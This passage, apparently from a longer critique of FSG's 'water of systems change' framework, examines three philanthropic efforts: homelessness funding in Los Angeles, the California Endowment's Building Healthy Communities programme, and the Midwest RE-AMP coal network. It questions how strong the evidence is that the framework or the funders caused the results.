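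FSG could have made a testable prediction. If it had predicted that fewer people would have marketplace plans in 2025 than in 2018 because beliefs hadn't shifted, it would have been wrong, since enrollment doubled. Even a loss of 7.3 million people would leave roughly 17 million enrolled, well above the 2018 figure. A prediction that Republicans would cut the law when they next controlled Congress and the White House would have come true, but any political reporter could have made it without the triangle.

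### Los Angeles before the triangle

The success story concerns chronic homelessness, or long or repeated homelessness among people with a disability. The favoured remedy is permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home that comes with social services. In Los Angeles the city controlled housing and the county controlled services. FSG wrote that the two governments "had never worked together" until the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation built relationships between them. A joint plan followed, and the city agreed to a $1.2 billion bond for 10,000 homes and the county to a sales tax worth $355 million a year for services. FSG thought the effect of these relationships "dwarfed" that of the foundation's own grants.

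The account oversimplifies what happened. The city and county already had a joint agency, the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which carried out the region's first homeless count in 2005. Neither government could approve the funding on its own, because California law required two-thirds of voters to approve each measure.

FSG was also involved, as Hilton's consultant. For *Phase I Findings* (2010), slides prepared for the foundation, FSG staff asked 15 local people what stood in the way of supportive housing. Their answers included poor collaboration between city and county and too little political will. FSG recommended educating officials, aligning public funds, creating one priority list for housing and training the organisations that provide it. Hilton's goals for 2011 to 2015 match that advice closely.

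This is decent evidence that consultants helped to shape a funding strategy, but they did so eight years before the triangle appeared, using a plain question and 15 interviews. The approach was also not new to Hilton, which had already spent $8 million with the non-profit Corporation for Supportive Housing between 2004 and 2010 to "seed systems change" in the county, as Funders Together to End Homelessness' *Lessons Learned in Ending Chronic Homelessness* recounts.

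### Who won the money

The fullest history is Abt Associates' *Proposition HHH / Measure H* (2018), named after the bond and the tax. Hilton commissioned it, but it credits others with most of the leading roles. County officials held 18 policy summits in late 2015 while the city wrote a matching plan, and both governments adopted their plans on the same day in February 2016. A council committee and the city's administrators then wrote the bond measure. The Corporation for Supportive Housing supplied the financial estimates and joined LAHSA and the charity United Way in pressing the council to ask for as much as it dared.

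United Way of Greater Los Angeles now makes a larger claim. Its *Home For Good* lists drafting both measures among the achievements of its homelessness programme, but the programme's own *Our History* says only that it helped.

Despite whatever trust Hilton had built, the county's elected supervisors refused to put the tax on the November 2016 ballot. They voted unanimously to put it on a March 2017 ballot only after an election brought in two new members.

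Voters had their own reasons to support the measures. Rents had risen faster than wages, tents had become more common on the pavements, and polls put homelessness at the top of the public's concerns. Many observers told Abt Associates that the measures would have failed a year or two earlier. If they were right, the measures passed in large part because the crisis had worsened.

Hilton contributed mostly indirectly. It funded United Way and the Corporation for Supportive Housing, and its senior programme officer sat on planning groups. Foundation staff also hosted private meetings for officials. United Way ran the community side of both campaigns. For the bond, it organised about 40 service providers, whose volunteers handwrote postcards to nearly 100,000 voters.

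The vote shares roughly indicate where such work could have been decisive. The bond won 76 per cent, so about 110,000 of its supporters would have had to vote no for it to fail. The tax won 69 per cent in a low-turnout election, so a switch of about 20,000 votes would have defeated it. A good campaign could plausibly have changed that many votes, but nobody measured whether this one did.

There is better evidence that Hilton's grantees influenced how the money would be used. Drafts of the bond had included general affordable housing and help for first-time buyers. Community organisations fought to focus it on supportive housing, which ended up with at least 80 per cent of the money. Both governments' plans also adopted the shared priority list that United Way's programme had spent years developing with Hilton's support.

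### What the bond built

When FSG published its paper, no homes paid for by the bond had opened. The first building opened on the last day of 2019. An early city audit found three buildings open with 179 supportive homes (LAist, *Homeless Housing Paid For By Taxpayer-Backed Initiative Still Expensive, Slow To Build*). By the end of 2022 there were nearly 2,300, and officials told the radio station KCRW that the city was on track for 10,519 by 2026 (*Prop HHH finally pays off*).

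The city fell short. At the end of 2025 it had finished 6,374 homes and had another 2,256 unfinished, according to the City of Los Angeles' *Proposition HHH Quarterly Report* (2026). The total of 8,630 is within the official target of 8,000 to 10,000 homes over ten years, but only if it includes the ordinary affordable flats and managers' flats in the buildings. In the nine earliest projects, 417 of the 615 homes are supportive housing.

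The city first expected to pay $350,000 to $414,000 per home, as L.A. Focus reported from the audits, but the Los Angeles City Controller found that homes under construction in 2021 cost an average of $596,846 and that projects took three to six years. Adams Terrace, a building of 86 homes, started construction two years late and cost $60 million, or about $702,000 per home, instead of $42 million.

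The bond covers only about $121,000 of the cost of each home. Developers have to find the rest from tax credits, loans and other public programmes, which takes time. In its 2010 slides, FSG had identified this fragmented funding as a problem and blamed it on poor coordination between agencies, but the funding remained fragmented even after coordination improved.

Finished buildings can also stay partly empty. FLOR 401 Lofts, in the Skid Row district, was ready for tenants in September 2020, but 43 of its 98 restricted flats were still empty on 1 January 2026, according to the City of Los Angeles' *Lease Up Status of Proposition HHH Permanent Supportive Housing Loan Program Projects* (2026).

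Some of the delay does support FSG's point about beliefs. In 2016 a councilman proposed supportive housing on city land in Venice, a beach district. Neighbours predicted ruin for their children and their property values, and more than a year later there was still no agreement. Three-quarters of the city's voters wanted the homes built, but many residents didn't want them nearby. In its evaluation for the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation (2018), Abt recommended that politicians lead public opinion and vote against it if necessary, which means going ahead before people have changed their minds.

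### More people housed, and more people homeless

With the new money, placements in permanent housing rose from 14,252 in 2017 to 22,659 in 2021, according to LAHSA figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Can homelessness in L.A. ever be rare, brief and nonrecurring* (2023).

Yet the county's January count of homeless people rose from 46,874 in 2016 to 57,794 in 2017, about 59,000 in 2019 and about 75,500 in 2023, before falling to about 72,300 in 2025. In terms of the bathtub, the county had widened the drain, the route out of homelessness, but the tap, the flow of people into it, ran even faster. In 2019, about 20,000 adults, more than half of those living outside, were homeless for the first time.

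FSG's passage about Los Angeles covers only how people leave chronic homelessness. Hilton had made the number of people entering it one of its four concerns for 2016 to 2020, but its evaluators reported that nobody knew much about how to target prevention.

In 2022 the city's voters approved another tax, Measure ULA, on expensive property sales. Officials are now weighing a plan to spend about $361 million of the revenue on more than 4,000 homes, according to CoStar's *Los Angeles mansion tax delivers first affordable housing project*. In 2024 the county's voters replaced the quarter-cent sales tax with a half-cent one that has no end date. Bridgespan notes that philanthropy helped fund the advocacy for that measure too.

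FSG had credited the changed relationship between the two governments with making the money possible, but the relationship has so far held up less well than the money. In April 2025 the county supervisors voted to take more than $300 million a year away from LAHSA, the joint agency, and to run the services through a new county department. The mayor had urged them not to.

### Hilton's evaluations

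Hilton hired Abt Associates, a research firm, in 2011 to judge whether its initiative was an effective way to end chronic homelessness in the county. By August 2015 the foundation had beaten several of its targets. It reported raising $562 million in public and private money, against a target of $205 million, and creating 5,434 supportive homes, against a target of 5,000.

Chronic homelessness still rose, from about 12,000 people in FSG's slides to 14,644 in the January 2016 count. Abt wrote in its evaluation for the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation that the number would probably have been much higher without the foundation. That is plausible because the foundation's grantees had placed more than 3,700 people in supportive housing, but Abt didn't estimate how many of them would have found a home anyway.

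Abt switched to contribution analysis for the next phase. Evaluators using this method infer that a programme helped if its theory is plausible, its activities took place, the expected results followed and other influences have been considered. On this basis, Abt rated the foundation's effect on political will in 2016 as "Strong Impact", both for its staff's work and for its grants. Abt drew on more than 50 interviews, many with foundation staff, grantees and officials, and used indicators that the foundation's staff had approved. A rating of this kind can show that Hilton was active in the right places, but not how much would have happened without it.

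Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation Chronic Homelessness Initiative* (2020) comes closer to a comparison. In the year to January 2019, homelessness in the county rose by 12 per cent and chronic homelessness by 17 per cent. Abt noted that other communities in southern California had seen larger percentage rises, and suggested that without the local investments the increase "might have been even greater". That is possible, but places that start with far fewer homeless people need only a modest number of new cases to produce a large percentage rise.

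### Choosing examples by how they ended

Both efforts began years before FSG drew its triangle. Like the Fair Futures coaching programme, they can illustrate a framework but can't show that using it leads to better decisions.

Picking examples after the fact can also make an ineffective approach look effective. Suppose 100 foundations try to bring rival agencies together, and 10 of them see a large new public budget follow. Another 100 try something else, and 10 of those see the same. Bringing agencies together has made no difference, but a writer who looks for inspiring cases in the first group will find 10, and each will read much like FSG's page on Los Angeles. People seldom write up the 90 disappointments, which would show how rarely a new budget followed.

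The triangle could also have fit the opposite result in Los Angeles. If the sales tax had lost those 20,000 votes and failed, the quarrel in Venice would have worked as an example of neglected mental models.

Better evidence would come from funders who used the triangle before choosing their grants and recorded what they would otherwise have funded. Someone would then have to track the results of both lists, including the grants that achieved nothing.

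## Building Healthy Communities in California

FSG's main example in 2018 was a programme that one foundation had designed, funded and changed as it went, so its funding decisions are easier to follow than those in Los Angeles. That foundation, the California Endowment, was created in 1996, when the insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company. In 2010 it began Building Healthy Communities, a ten-year effort to improve health in 14 poor communities, including Boyle Heights in Los Angeles, South Sacramento, and Del Norte County with its neighbouring tribal lands in the far north-west. It also funded state policy campaigns, hoping that the local and statewide work would strengthen each other.

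The Endowment planned to spend $1 billion but eventually invested more. *Toward Health and Racial Equity* (Farrow, Rogers and Henderson-Frakes, 2020) puts the total at $1.75 billion, *Evolution not Revolution* (Williams-Pulfer, 2023) at $1.78 billion, and *Pathways to Power* (2022), an impact report by the Center for Outcomes Research and Education (CORE), at about $1.8 billion. These look like one total rounded in different ways. Part of the excess probably came from a special fund that the board authorised for the Affordable Care Act, and from a burst in 2016 of programme-related investments, which are loans and similar financing that a foundation expects to get back.

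The money went out in 10,615 grants and investments, or about $170,000 each on average. Williams-Pulfer counts 743 grantees. If both counts cover the same money, the average grantee received 14 separate awards over the decade. The Endowment had committed itself to its places for ten years, but it seems to have paid many of the organisations in them a little at a time. (Williams-Pulfer also mentions a review of 15,000 grants, which doesn't fit the other count and may rest on a different definition.)

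### Ten outcomes and an argument

The Endowment first set its own goals. It listed ten outcomes, such as health coverage for all children, neighbourhoods safe from violence and land use that promotes health. It also named four "big results": a regular source of care for every child, a reversal of childhood obesity, better school attendance and less youth violence. Each community then wrote a plan. The Endowment told residents that they would lead the work but should fit the ten outcomes into it.

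Farrow and colleagues recount that many local leaders thought the four results were important, but their own priorities were harsh school discipline, criminal justice, rising rents and pollution. One of the Endowment's managers recalled that staff had expected teenagers to ask for health centres in their schools, but the teenagers asked for the police to leave.

School discipline is the clearest case of a changed decision, because it's possible to say who asked for the change, who agreed to it and what the foundation had been planning before. Preskill, Mack and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Review*, report that students and organisers, particularly in Fresno, raised the issue with the Endowment's local staff. The staff who handled state policy had not made it a priority, but they looked into it and found that several other communities were already working on it. They also saw that changes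 in state policy could move schools away from "zero tolerance" punishments. The Endowment then backed a statewide campaign.

The Endowment had also given each community its own programme manager and grant budget. Many of these managers lived in or near the communities they funded, and they came to feel answerable to the residents. Over time they moved money from services to community organising, in which residents choose a demand together and press officials to meet it. The Endowment cut its support for organisations that could not move beyond running programmes, and a larger share of the money went to organisations led by people of colour.

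In 2010, before most of the arguments with residents, the Endowment's senior vice-president Tony Iton told the board that early funding in most of the communities would go disproportionately into advocacy. Jim Keddy, who took charge of learning and evaluation in 2011, had spent more than 20 years as a community organiser and had sat on the board since 2005. Robert Ross, the Endowment's president, gave his own staff too little credit when he later said that "nobody taught us about power-building but community". The residents' objections seem to have changed which issues the Endowment would fund more than they changed its willingness to pay for organising.

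### FSG's review after three years

In 2013 the Endowment hired FSG to examine the programme's progress. FSG interviewed staff, board members and outside partners, surveyed managers, held focus groups and studied two of the communities closely, along with the programme's work with boys and young men of color.

Preskill and colleagues found a good deal of confusion at the Endowment, which was using five overlapping frameworks to describe its aims. About half the managers surveyed did not think the foundation shared an understanding of its goals. Eleven of the 13 local programme managers who answered said they could not realistically fund the range of issues expected of them. Each community had a "hub", a group meant to bring everyone together and settle disputes, but the hubs had no authority over grants. Some officials felt alienated when organisers the Endowment was paying began to campaign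 against them. In Santa Ana, a local partner worried about one young leader who had dropped out of college and another who had withdrawn from classes.

FSG gave the Endowment questions rather than recommendations. It asked, for example, whether the foundation was comfortable letting residents' views "trump the voices of others". But it stressed that an adaptive strategy still needs specific goals and leaders who choose what not to fund. The Endowment was slow to set those goals. Williams-Pulfer counted at least six frameworks that it had issued by 2015, and it adopted another in 2016.

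FSG praised the organising in the review it delivered in November 2013, but the review can't have started it. Farrow and colleagues report that grants devoted at least partly to "people power" rose sharply in 2012 and 2013, when they reached roughly 84 per cent of all grants. The review may have encouraged the Endowment to go further, since in 2014 it rewrote its theory of how the programme worked, giving resident power and youth leadership a central place.

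When Kania, Kramer and Senge presented the programme as a model in 2018, their firm, FSG, had already worked for the foundation that ran it, as it had for Hilton in Los Angeles. Other FSG staff had written the review. From this work, the firm knew the programme unusually well, including its muddles, but it also had some stake in the programme's success.

### How much money moved

The size of the programme's shift to organising depends heavily on which spending counts as organising. Farrow and colleagues attribute roughly 77 per cent of the programme's spending to building power, which would be about $1.35 billion. CORE puts $229.8 million, or about 13 per cent, in its category for voice, power and community engagement.

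The gap probably comes from grants with several purposes. If a clinic received money to treat patients and to train some of them to speak at council meetings, the whole grant could enter the larger total because part of it was devoted to people power. CORE's categories also overlap. It assigns $785 million to schools, $767 million to health care and $255 million to housing and jobs. With the organising money, these come to just over $2 billion, more than the programme spent. FSG's review cites a much lower count of $5.4 million in Endowment grants for "community organizing" between 2009 and 2012, which was still more than any other American foundation gave.

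CORE reports that organising money per resident grew between 2012 and 2014 and then stayed roughly level, while the Endowment's language kept getting stronger. In 2016 the Endowment called power-building its most important strategy and put people power first in its new framework, and in 2019 the board made it the first of three "bold ideas" for the next decade. Over the same years, money for housing and jobs rose from $46 to $89 per resident. Some of that may have gone to organisers working on rents, in which case CORE's organising category would miss part of the change. But on these figures, the early talk of resident power accompanied a real shift in grants, while much of the later talk described an existing pattern of spending.

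### What organising did to turnout

The best evidence on the programme's effects concerns voting. CORE's 2022 report includes an analysis of voter turnout, and a journal published a fuller account in 2023.

The researchers read the descriptions of all 10,615 grants and investments and picked out those that supported organising, voting rights, voter engagement, residents' voice or their representation in positions of power. These totalled just over $229 million. For each election, they added up this spending in a community over the fiscal year of the election and the one before, then divided it by the number of adults who lived there. They measured turnout as the share of registered voters who cast a vote in the primary and general elections of 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2018, using census tracts, small areas that usually have a few thousand residents.

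The Endowment had deliberately chosen places with high unemployment, few homeowners and poor health, so a simple comparison with the rest of California would be misleading. The researchers therefore used each tract's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to be in one of the 14 communities. Among tracts outside the programme, they gave more weight to those most like the chosen ones. Before weighting, the two groups differed by about one standard deviation on the characteristics used, a very large gap. After weighting, they differed by 0.044 standard deviations. The statistical model also adjusted for unemployment, home ownership, race and limited English.

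In 2012, each extra dollar per adult was associated with turnout 0.31 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.39). The association was weaker but still positive in every later election.

CORE's results imply that an average community has about 35,000 registered voters. If it also had 50,000 adults, an invented figure, an extra $10 per adult would cost $500,000. At the 2012 rate, turnout would be 3.1 points higher, or 1,085 more votes (interval 840 to 1,365), at roughly $460 each. In midterm elections, according to CORE, an extra $50 per adult was associated with turnout only 2.8 points higher, so $10 would go with about 200 more votes, at some $2,500 each. Organisers were trying to do much more than raise turnout, so these figures aren't a fair price for all their work, but they show how much the cost per extra vote depends on the year.

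Those extra votes might also have come without the money. Suppose one community has a strong network of organisers and another has none. The first can use $20 per adult in grants, while the second can use only $10. Even without grants, the organisers would have made turnout in the first community 3.1 points higher than in the second. A researcher who compares the two will find 0.31 points of extra turnout for each extra dollar per adult, even if the grants had no effect.

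Something like this may well have happened. Preskill and colleagues found that some communities had organisers with experience who were ready to act when the programme began, whereas Del Norte had no organisation able to take on the work. Unemployment and home ownership don't capture that difference. The analysis also omits money from other funders. In 2012, the year with the largest effect, youth and community groups were campaigning for Proposition 30, a ballot measure on school funding, and paid for any lobbying with money from other sources. The study suggests the grants had more effect in 2012 because they were new. The ballot measure is at least as good an explanation, although the Endowment's grants may have helped to build groups capable of campaigning for it.

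The size of the 2012 estimate is another reason for doubt. The Endowment spent an average of $44 per adult before each election. At 0.31 percentage points per dollar, that would raise turnout by almost 14 points, which is hard to believe of any programme that focused mostly on things other than voting.

Other features of the study could hide a real effect. A tract counted as part of the programme even if only a tenth of it lay inside one of the communities, so some of the voters in the sample may never have met an organiser. Turnout was also measured as a share of registered voters, so it can fall when organisers register new people. If 21,000 of 35,000 registered voters cast a ballot, turnout is 60 per cent. If organisers then register another 1,000 people and half of them vote, the community gains 500 votes but its turnout falls slightly.

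The researchers could have tested the main objection with data they already had. California's election database goes back to 1994, but they analysed only elections held after the programme started. If turnout in 2006 and 2008 was already unexpectedly high in the communities that later received the most money, something other than the grants was raising it. If it wasn't, the evidence that the grants raised turnout would be much stronger. Organising money probably raised turnout somewhat, but the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

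### Schools, homes and health

CORE used similar methods to examine whether the Endowment's other spending was associated with better schools, housing and health. The table shows its model's estimates with no investment and with an investment of $50 per person, or $75 for health care.

| Measure | No investment | With investment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with caring adults at school, poorest schools | 62% | 64% |
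| Students who feel connected to school, poorest schools | 77% | 77% (a very slight rise) |
| Overcrowded homes, where half the residents are immigrants | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Residents who put off care because of cost | 12% | 11% |
| Residents in excellent or very good health, by their own account | 49% | 50% |
| Residents with no usual doctor or clinic | 24% | 24% |

The table leaves out the worst results. More investment was associated with a one- or two-point lower share of students who felt they took a meaningful part in school life, and with more people travelling over an hour to work. It made no detectable difference to the share of households with high housing costs. Of the ten measures, five improved, three showed no significant change and two got worse. Two of the five improvements appeared only after CORE separated the poorest schools from the others.

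CORE treats the good and bad results differently. It reasonably suggests that long commutes have many causes and that the question about taking part in school may fit the programme poorly. Overcrowding has many causes too, but CORE writes in its heading for that result that the programme "helped reduce overcrowding", even though it tells readers elsewhere in the report to treat its findings "only as measures of association". Its executive summary omits the commuting result.

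The health results matter most because the programme aimed to improve health, but they are among the weakest. CORE had to use county-wide survey data, although the Endowment worked in particular neighbourhoods. Three of the 14 communities (Boyle Heights, South Los Angeles and Long Beach) are in Los Angeles County. Even a large improvement in Boyle Heights would hardly change the county's figure, which could easily change because of events elsewhere in the county. In the counties with programme communities, the share of residents who called their health excellent or very good fell between 2012 and 2018. CORE's positive estimate means only that, after adjustment, health did a little better where spending was higher.

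The evidence on insurance is somewhat better. According to CORE's summary, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles compared the 14 communities with similar places at the programme's midpoint and found that the share of people without insurance had fallen more in the programme's communities. Residents were no more likely than those in the similar places to have a usual source of care, which agrees with CORE's own result.

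These comparisons would miss what may be the Endowment's biggest success. Its "Health4All" campaign pressed California to cover residents regardless of immigration status, and the state extended coverage to undocumented children in 2016 and to undocumented young adults in 2019. Children in every county became eligible, so comparing counties with and without programme communities would show little or no effect. Farrow and colleagues quote a state commissioner, Ricardo Lara, who said that the Endowment's resources "made all the difference". His testimony is useful, but the federal health law, other advocates and a sympathetic legislature also made expansion more likely. Nobody has estimated when the state would have acted without the Endowment.

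### What 1,715 victories add up to

CORE reports that, by its end, the Endowment's programme had helped to bring about 1,715 changes in policies and systems. Farrow and colleagues count more than 1,250 local changes alone. Both counts include some physical improvements.

The count is decent evidence about what grantees were doing. An organisation that only treats patients or runs after-school clubs doesn't usually get laws or budgets changed, so a total in the hundreds or thousands suggests that the Endowment paid for a different kind of work.

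The total number of achievements is much weaker evidence of results, because it gives every achievement the same weight. Those that evaluators credit to the programme's partners include a neighbourhood skatepark and a commitment by local governments in the Salinas and Pajaro valleys to produce 3,500 more homes. CORE's list also includes recommendations for making a new university campus in Richmond benefit local people, but the university never built the campus, mainly because of budget cuts.

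The count also lacks a comparison with similar communities outside the programme. Fourteen communities with city councils, school boards and active residents will change many policies in ten years whether or not a foundation is involved. If similar communities made 1,500 such changes over the decade, the programme would account for 215 at most; if they made 300, it might account for well over a thousand. The Endowment began to collect descriptions of the changes only in 2015, halfway through, and didn't collect them for places outside the programme. CORE also notes that 45 per cent of the changes were directly linked to at least one other and takes this as a sign of momentum, but it could equally mean that one campaign often produced several entries.

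A single change can matter more than hundreds of others. In 2013 and 2014, youth groups from the three communities in Los Angeles County successfully campaigned for a new discipline policy in the city's school district. Suspensions in the district fell from nearly 75,000 in 2008 to 6,400 in 2018, but some of that decline may have come before the campaign, since the figures begin about five years earlier. Estimating the campaign's effect would require the number for 2012 and the trend in other large districts.

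According to Williams-Pulfer, board members heard the rising count of wins at meeting after meeting, and the two people who ran evaluation in the later years came to think that it distracted the board from the aim of building power. They arranged for each board member to follow one of the communities instead. Sandy Chiang, a programme manager, recalled that residents said they "did not feel the impact of these wins".

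### What the six conditions had to do with it

The Endowment changed which organisations and issues it funded and the measures it used to judge them, mostly between 2010 and 2014, under pressure from residents and its own staff. Kania, Kramer and Senge published their triangle in June 2018, when funding for organising had been level for about four years and the programme had two years left, so the triangle can't have caused these changes. Any influence more likely ran from California to FSG.

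The Endowment's experience also doesn't fit the triangle perfectly, because FSG treated mental models as more transformative than power, while the Endowment put power first. Its halfway report called building healthier communities "fundamentally a game of power, voice and advocacy". The Endowment did try to change how Californians thought about health, paying for billboards that said people's zip code shouldn't predict how long they would live, but it treated this as one part of building power. Residents changed the Endowment's own mind about school discipline by arguing with it.

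Even after $1.8 billion in spending, it is still unclear whether gaining power improves residents' health. CORE acknowledges that a true test would need to show whether health, schools and housing improved most where residents gained the most power. It couldn't run that test because the data on power and health covered different areas and years. Instead, it examined direct links between spending and results, which would look the same even if the clinics and enrolment drives had produced all the improvement and organising had contributed nothing.

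The Endowment could have learned more, at little extra cost, if it had planned a comparison in 2009. It could have listed 28 communities it was willing to fund, chosen 14 by lot, and tracked turnout, insurance, health and policy changes in all 28. A sample of that size would still have missed small effects. But the Endowment could have compared the number of victories in funded and unfunded communities, knowing that chance, rather than the presence of good organisers, had decided where the money went.

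## The RE-AMP energy network in the American Midwest

The California Endowment chose its goals, started spending and then learned from residents what else it should fund. The Garfield Foundation, a much smaller environmental funder, started with analysis. In 2003 it brought funders and campaigners together to map the causes of the Midwest's dependence on coal power, and it set aside money for whatever strategies the mapping produced. The resulting network, RE-AMP, is a better test of systems thinking than FSG's own examples, because the analysis came before the grants and included the feedback loops missing from FSG's triangle.

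### A year before the first campaign

Jennie Curtis, Garfield's executive director, recalled in Alliance magazine that board members were impressed by individual grantees but saw little progress on the larger problem. According to a Rockefeller Foundation profile, fragmentation troubled her staff. Charities with the same aim were promoting solutions that didn't fit together, and funders working on the same issue were backing very different approaches.

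The Garfield Foundation looked for a region where existing efforts were falling short and people wanted to try something else, and it chose to work on electricity in the Midwest. One founding member recalled, "We were sick of losing on this issue."

Seven other funders and twelve non-profits from six states joined. Curtis asked the funders to contribute their time and experience, and to be willing to redirect grants if what they learned justified it. Garfield paid nearly all the early costs. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Investing in Networks Grows Impact*, Garfield also committed $500,000 a year in grants for five years, on condition that the strategies drew on the systems analysis and got members working together. Foundations seldom commit money before anyone knows what it will fund.

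The group gave itself one question: how could these states cut greenhouse gas emissions from electricity by 80 per cent by 2030? A consultant, Scott Spann, interviewed participants about what caused what and merged their answers into a single diagram of loops. The group worked through it in several meetings over about a year, looking for points where a push would move the rest. It settled on four goals:

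- stop new coal plants
- close existing ones
- make renewable power a viable alternative
- use electricity more efficiently

### How one coal plant leads to another

One loop in such a system, much simplified, begins when a utility builds a coal plant. Regulators usually let the utility recover the cost from its customers over several decades, so it wants to run the plant for that long and sell plenty of power. It buys little wind power and has a reason to resist efficiency programmes, which would cut its sales. Wind companies stay small and their power stays expensive. Few workers or landowners depend on them, so few people lobby for them. When demand next grows, coal looks like the only safe choice, and the regulator approves another plant.

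Each new wind farm gives more people a stake in wind power, and they then press for policies that help build the next one. This is a reinforcing loop, and it can also run in reverse. Utilities and coal companies, though, tend to fight back once they see what they are losing, which is a balancing loop with a delay.

A hypothetical example shows why the group wanted to pursue all four goals at once. Suppose the region uses 100 units of electricity a year, 70 of them from coal, and coal causes all the emissions. An 80 per cent cut in emissions then requires eliminating 56 units of coal power. Efficiency could save 20 and new wind farms could supply 36, but unless the coal plants close, their owners can sell the surplus to other states. If utilities also build coal plants that produce 10 units, campaigners need another 10 units of savings or wind power to offset them.

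The funders arguably didn't need a year to work out these four goals. Burning less coal for electricity means building fewer coal plants, closing old ones, replacing their power and using less of it, and an energy analyst could have listed those steps in an afternoon. The loop diagram also doesn't show how strong each link is, so the funders couldn't use it to decide how to divide a budget among the goals.

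The year may still have been worthwhile if it produced agreement that a consultant's memo would not have. All twenty participants concluded that they couldn't carry on as before. That agreement is weaker evidence for the map than it looks, because the non-profits may have felt pressure to agree in front of eight foundations that might fund them.

Meadows's ranking would have been a poor guide here, because coal plants are physical structure, which she put tenth of twelve. But she also thought the time to influence physical structure is before anyone builds it, which is a very good argument for fighting new coal plants, since they can run for forty years or more.

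### What the funders did differently

The best evidence that a funding decision changed is the shift from promoting renewable energy to retiring coal plants. A biography of Curtis published by CLEAN (2022), a climate education network, describes the project Garfield originally selected as "advancing renewable energy in the Midwest", and the name RE-AMP first stood for Renewable Energy Alignment Mapping Project. But when the mapping ended, the funders committed another $2 million to start work on retiring coal plants. However, some of them may already have been paying for campaigns against coal.

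The members also changed who made decisions. They formed a working group for each of the four goals and a steering committee of thirteen, on which foundations held only four seats. Garfield paid a full-time consultant, Rick Reed, to coordinate the network and assigned about a quarter of Curtis's time to it. In 2007 the funders created the Global Warming Strategic Action Fund, a pool for quick grants to state campaigns. The contributing funders and the steering committee allocated the money together, and the pool reached $2.5 million in 2014.

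Keith Reopelle of the advocacy group Clean Wisconsin said the arrangement made it easier for environmental groups "to know what is going to be funded". It also put people from organisations eligible for grants on the committee that helped award them. An outsider with a better idea might have struggled to have it considered.

Some of the grants paid for research and journalism, which campaign funders don't usually support. Media Impact Funders' *RE-AMP & Midwest Energy News* lists about $120,000 for polling and research on how to talk about energy. It also describes a new publication, *Midwest Energy News*, which the Joyce Foundation funded with about $125,000 a year. The Charles Stewart Mott Foundation added $50,000 for reporting on Ohio, and the George Gund Foundation added $40,000 for reporting in Michigan.

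From 2004 to 2013 Garfield put $8.8 million into the network, and 25 other foundations brought the total to more than $24 million. This came to about $300,000 per state per year once the network covered eight states. Network Impact's *Multi-funder investing in Re-Amp Network*, which reports on a financial review that Garfield invited, concludes that a modest foundation can leverage its dollars "many times over" in this way. Over the decade, though, the other foundations gave only about $1.70 for each dollar from Garfield. The ratio was higher by 2007, when they covered 75 per cent of the budget.

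The totals leave out grants that foundations made directly to member organisations, so more money probably followed the network's strategy than they show. But some of these foundations already funded environmental work in the Midwest and would have spent part of the money there without RE-AMP. Leverage in this sense measures who contributed and can't show how much of the money was new.

### Twenty-eight plants, or a hundred and fifty

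Nine years into the network's work, Curtis credited it with halting 28 new coal plants, which she equated with taking 23 million cars off the road, and with helping legislators pass efficiency policies in six states. Media Impact Funders gives the same two achievements as the biggest result of the network's communications work, but the network as a whole and its communications work can't both have full credit.

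The later claims are bigger and less careful. *Investing in Networks Grows Impact* credits members with helping to retire more than 150 coal plants. But in 2015 the Sierra Club counted about 200 plants retired or due to retire in the whole United States. The Midwest is very unlikely to have had three-quarters of them, so the RE-AMP figure may count generating units, and one plant can have several.

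The same article says that members stopped anyone from planning a new plant in the eight states unless it was carbon neutral. This can't be right as written, because developers planned and built several large gas plants in Ohio during those years, and Prairie State, one of the largest coal plants built in the US this century, opened in Illinois in 2012.

The claim about the 28 coal plants is more believable, and the result would be impressive even if the claim were greatly overstated. If developers would have built only 10 of the plants, gas plants with half the emissions took their place, and RE-AMP deserves a tenth of the credit, the saving falls from the emissions of 23 million cars to those of about 410,000, or roughly 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If that saving lasted just one year, the network's $24 million would come to about $13 a tonne. The true cost is higher because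 the $24 million omits direct grants to members, but a coal plant also emits for much longer than a year.

These guesses could be far too generous to RE-AMP. In 2007 the US Department of Energy listed about 150 proposed coal plants nationwide, and developers never built most of them. Construction costs were climbing, investors expected a price on carbon, and the recession of 2008 cut demand for power. Proposed plants also failed in states that had no network like RE-AMP, so many of the 28 would probably have failed without it.

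### Cheap gas, federal rules and the Sierra Club

Cheap gas helps explain the closing of old plants, but not the earliest cancellations, which came while gas was still expensive. The average US gas price fell from about $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012, as drillers opened up shale. NRDC's *A Vision for Midwest Zero-Carbon Power Starts to Take Shape* attributes much of the region's move away from coal to "new market realities", meaning cheap renewables and record-low gas prices. NRDC is an environmental group with reason to credit campaigners, which makes its judgement more persuasive. Tierney (2023), of the consultancy Analysis Group, adds that newer, more efficient power plants put further pressure on coal.

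Ohio's coal closures support the market explanation. NRDC found that more than half the coal capacity going offline in its count was in Ohio, which sits on large reserves of shale gas. The state's politics were moving against the network at the time. In 2019 its legislature cut the renewable energy target, ended the efficiency mandate and subsidised two old coal plants. The utility FirstEnergy, which wanted the same law to bail out two nuclear plants, had secretly paid about $60 million to a group that the speaker of the state House controlled. The balancing loop that RE-AMP had mapped did exist, and FirstEnergy alone spent more than twice as much on this one law as RE-AMP raised in its first ten years.

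Federal policy also mattered. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited mercury and other toxic emissions, so owners of old plants had to choose between installing expensive equipment and closing. A federal tax credit supported wind farms, including those in Iowa. The state generated five times as much wind and solar power in 2018 as in 2008.

RE-AMP's supporters also argue that progress in the Midwest helped make possible the EPA's Clean Power Plan, a 2014 proposal to cut emissions from the nation's power plants to 30 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and it never took effect, but power plant emissions still fell past the 30 per cent target around 2019.

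The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign also fought coal plants across the country, including in the Midwest. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg's foundation gave it $50 million, about twice RE-AMP's total for the decade. A regulator who heard from both a Sierra Club lawyer and a RE-AMP member before a plant closed can't easily say which one mattered, and each organisation can honestly list the closure as a success.

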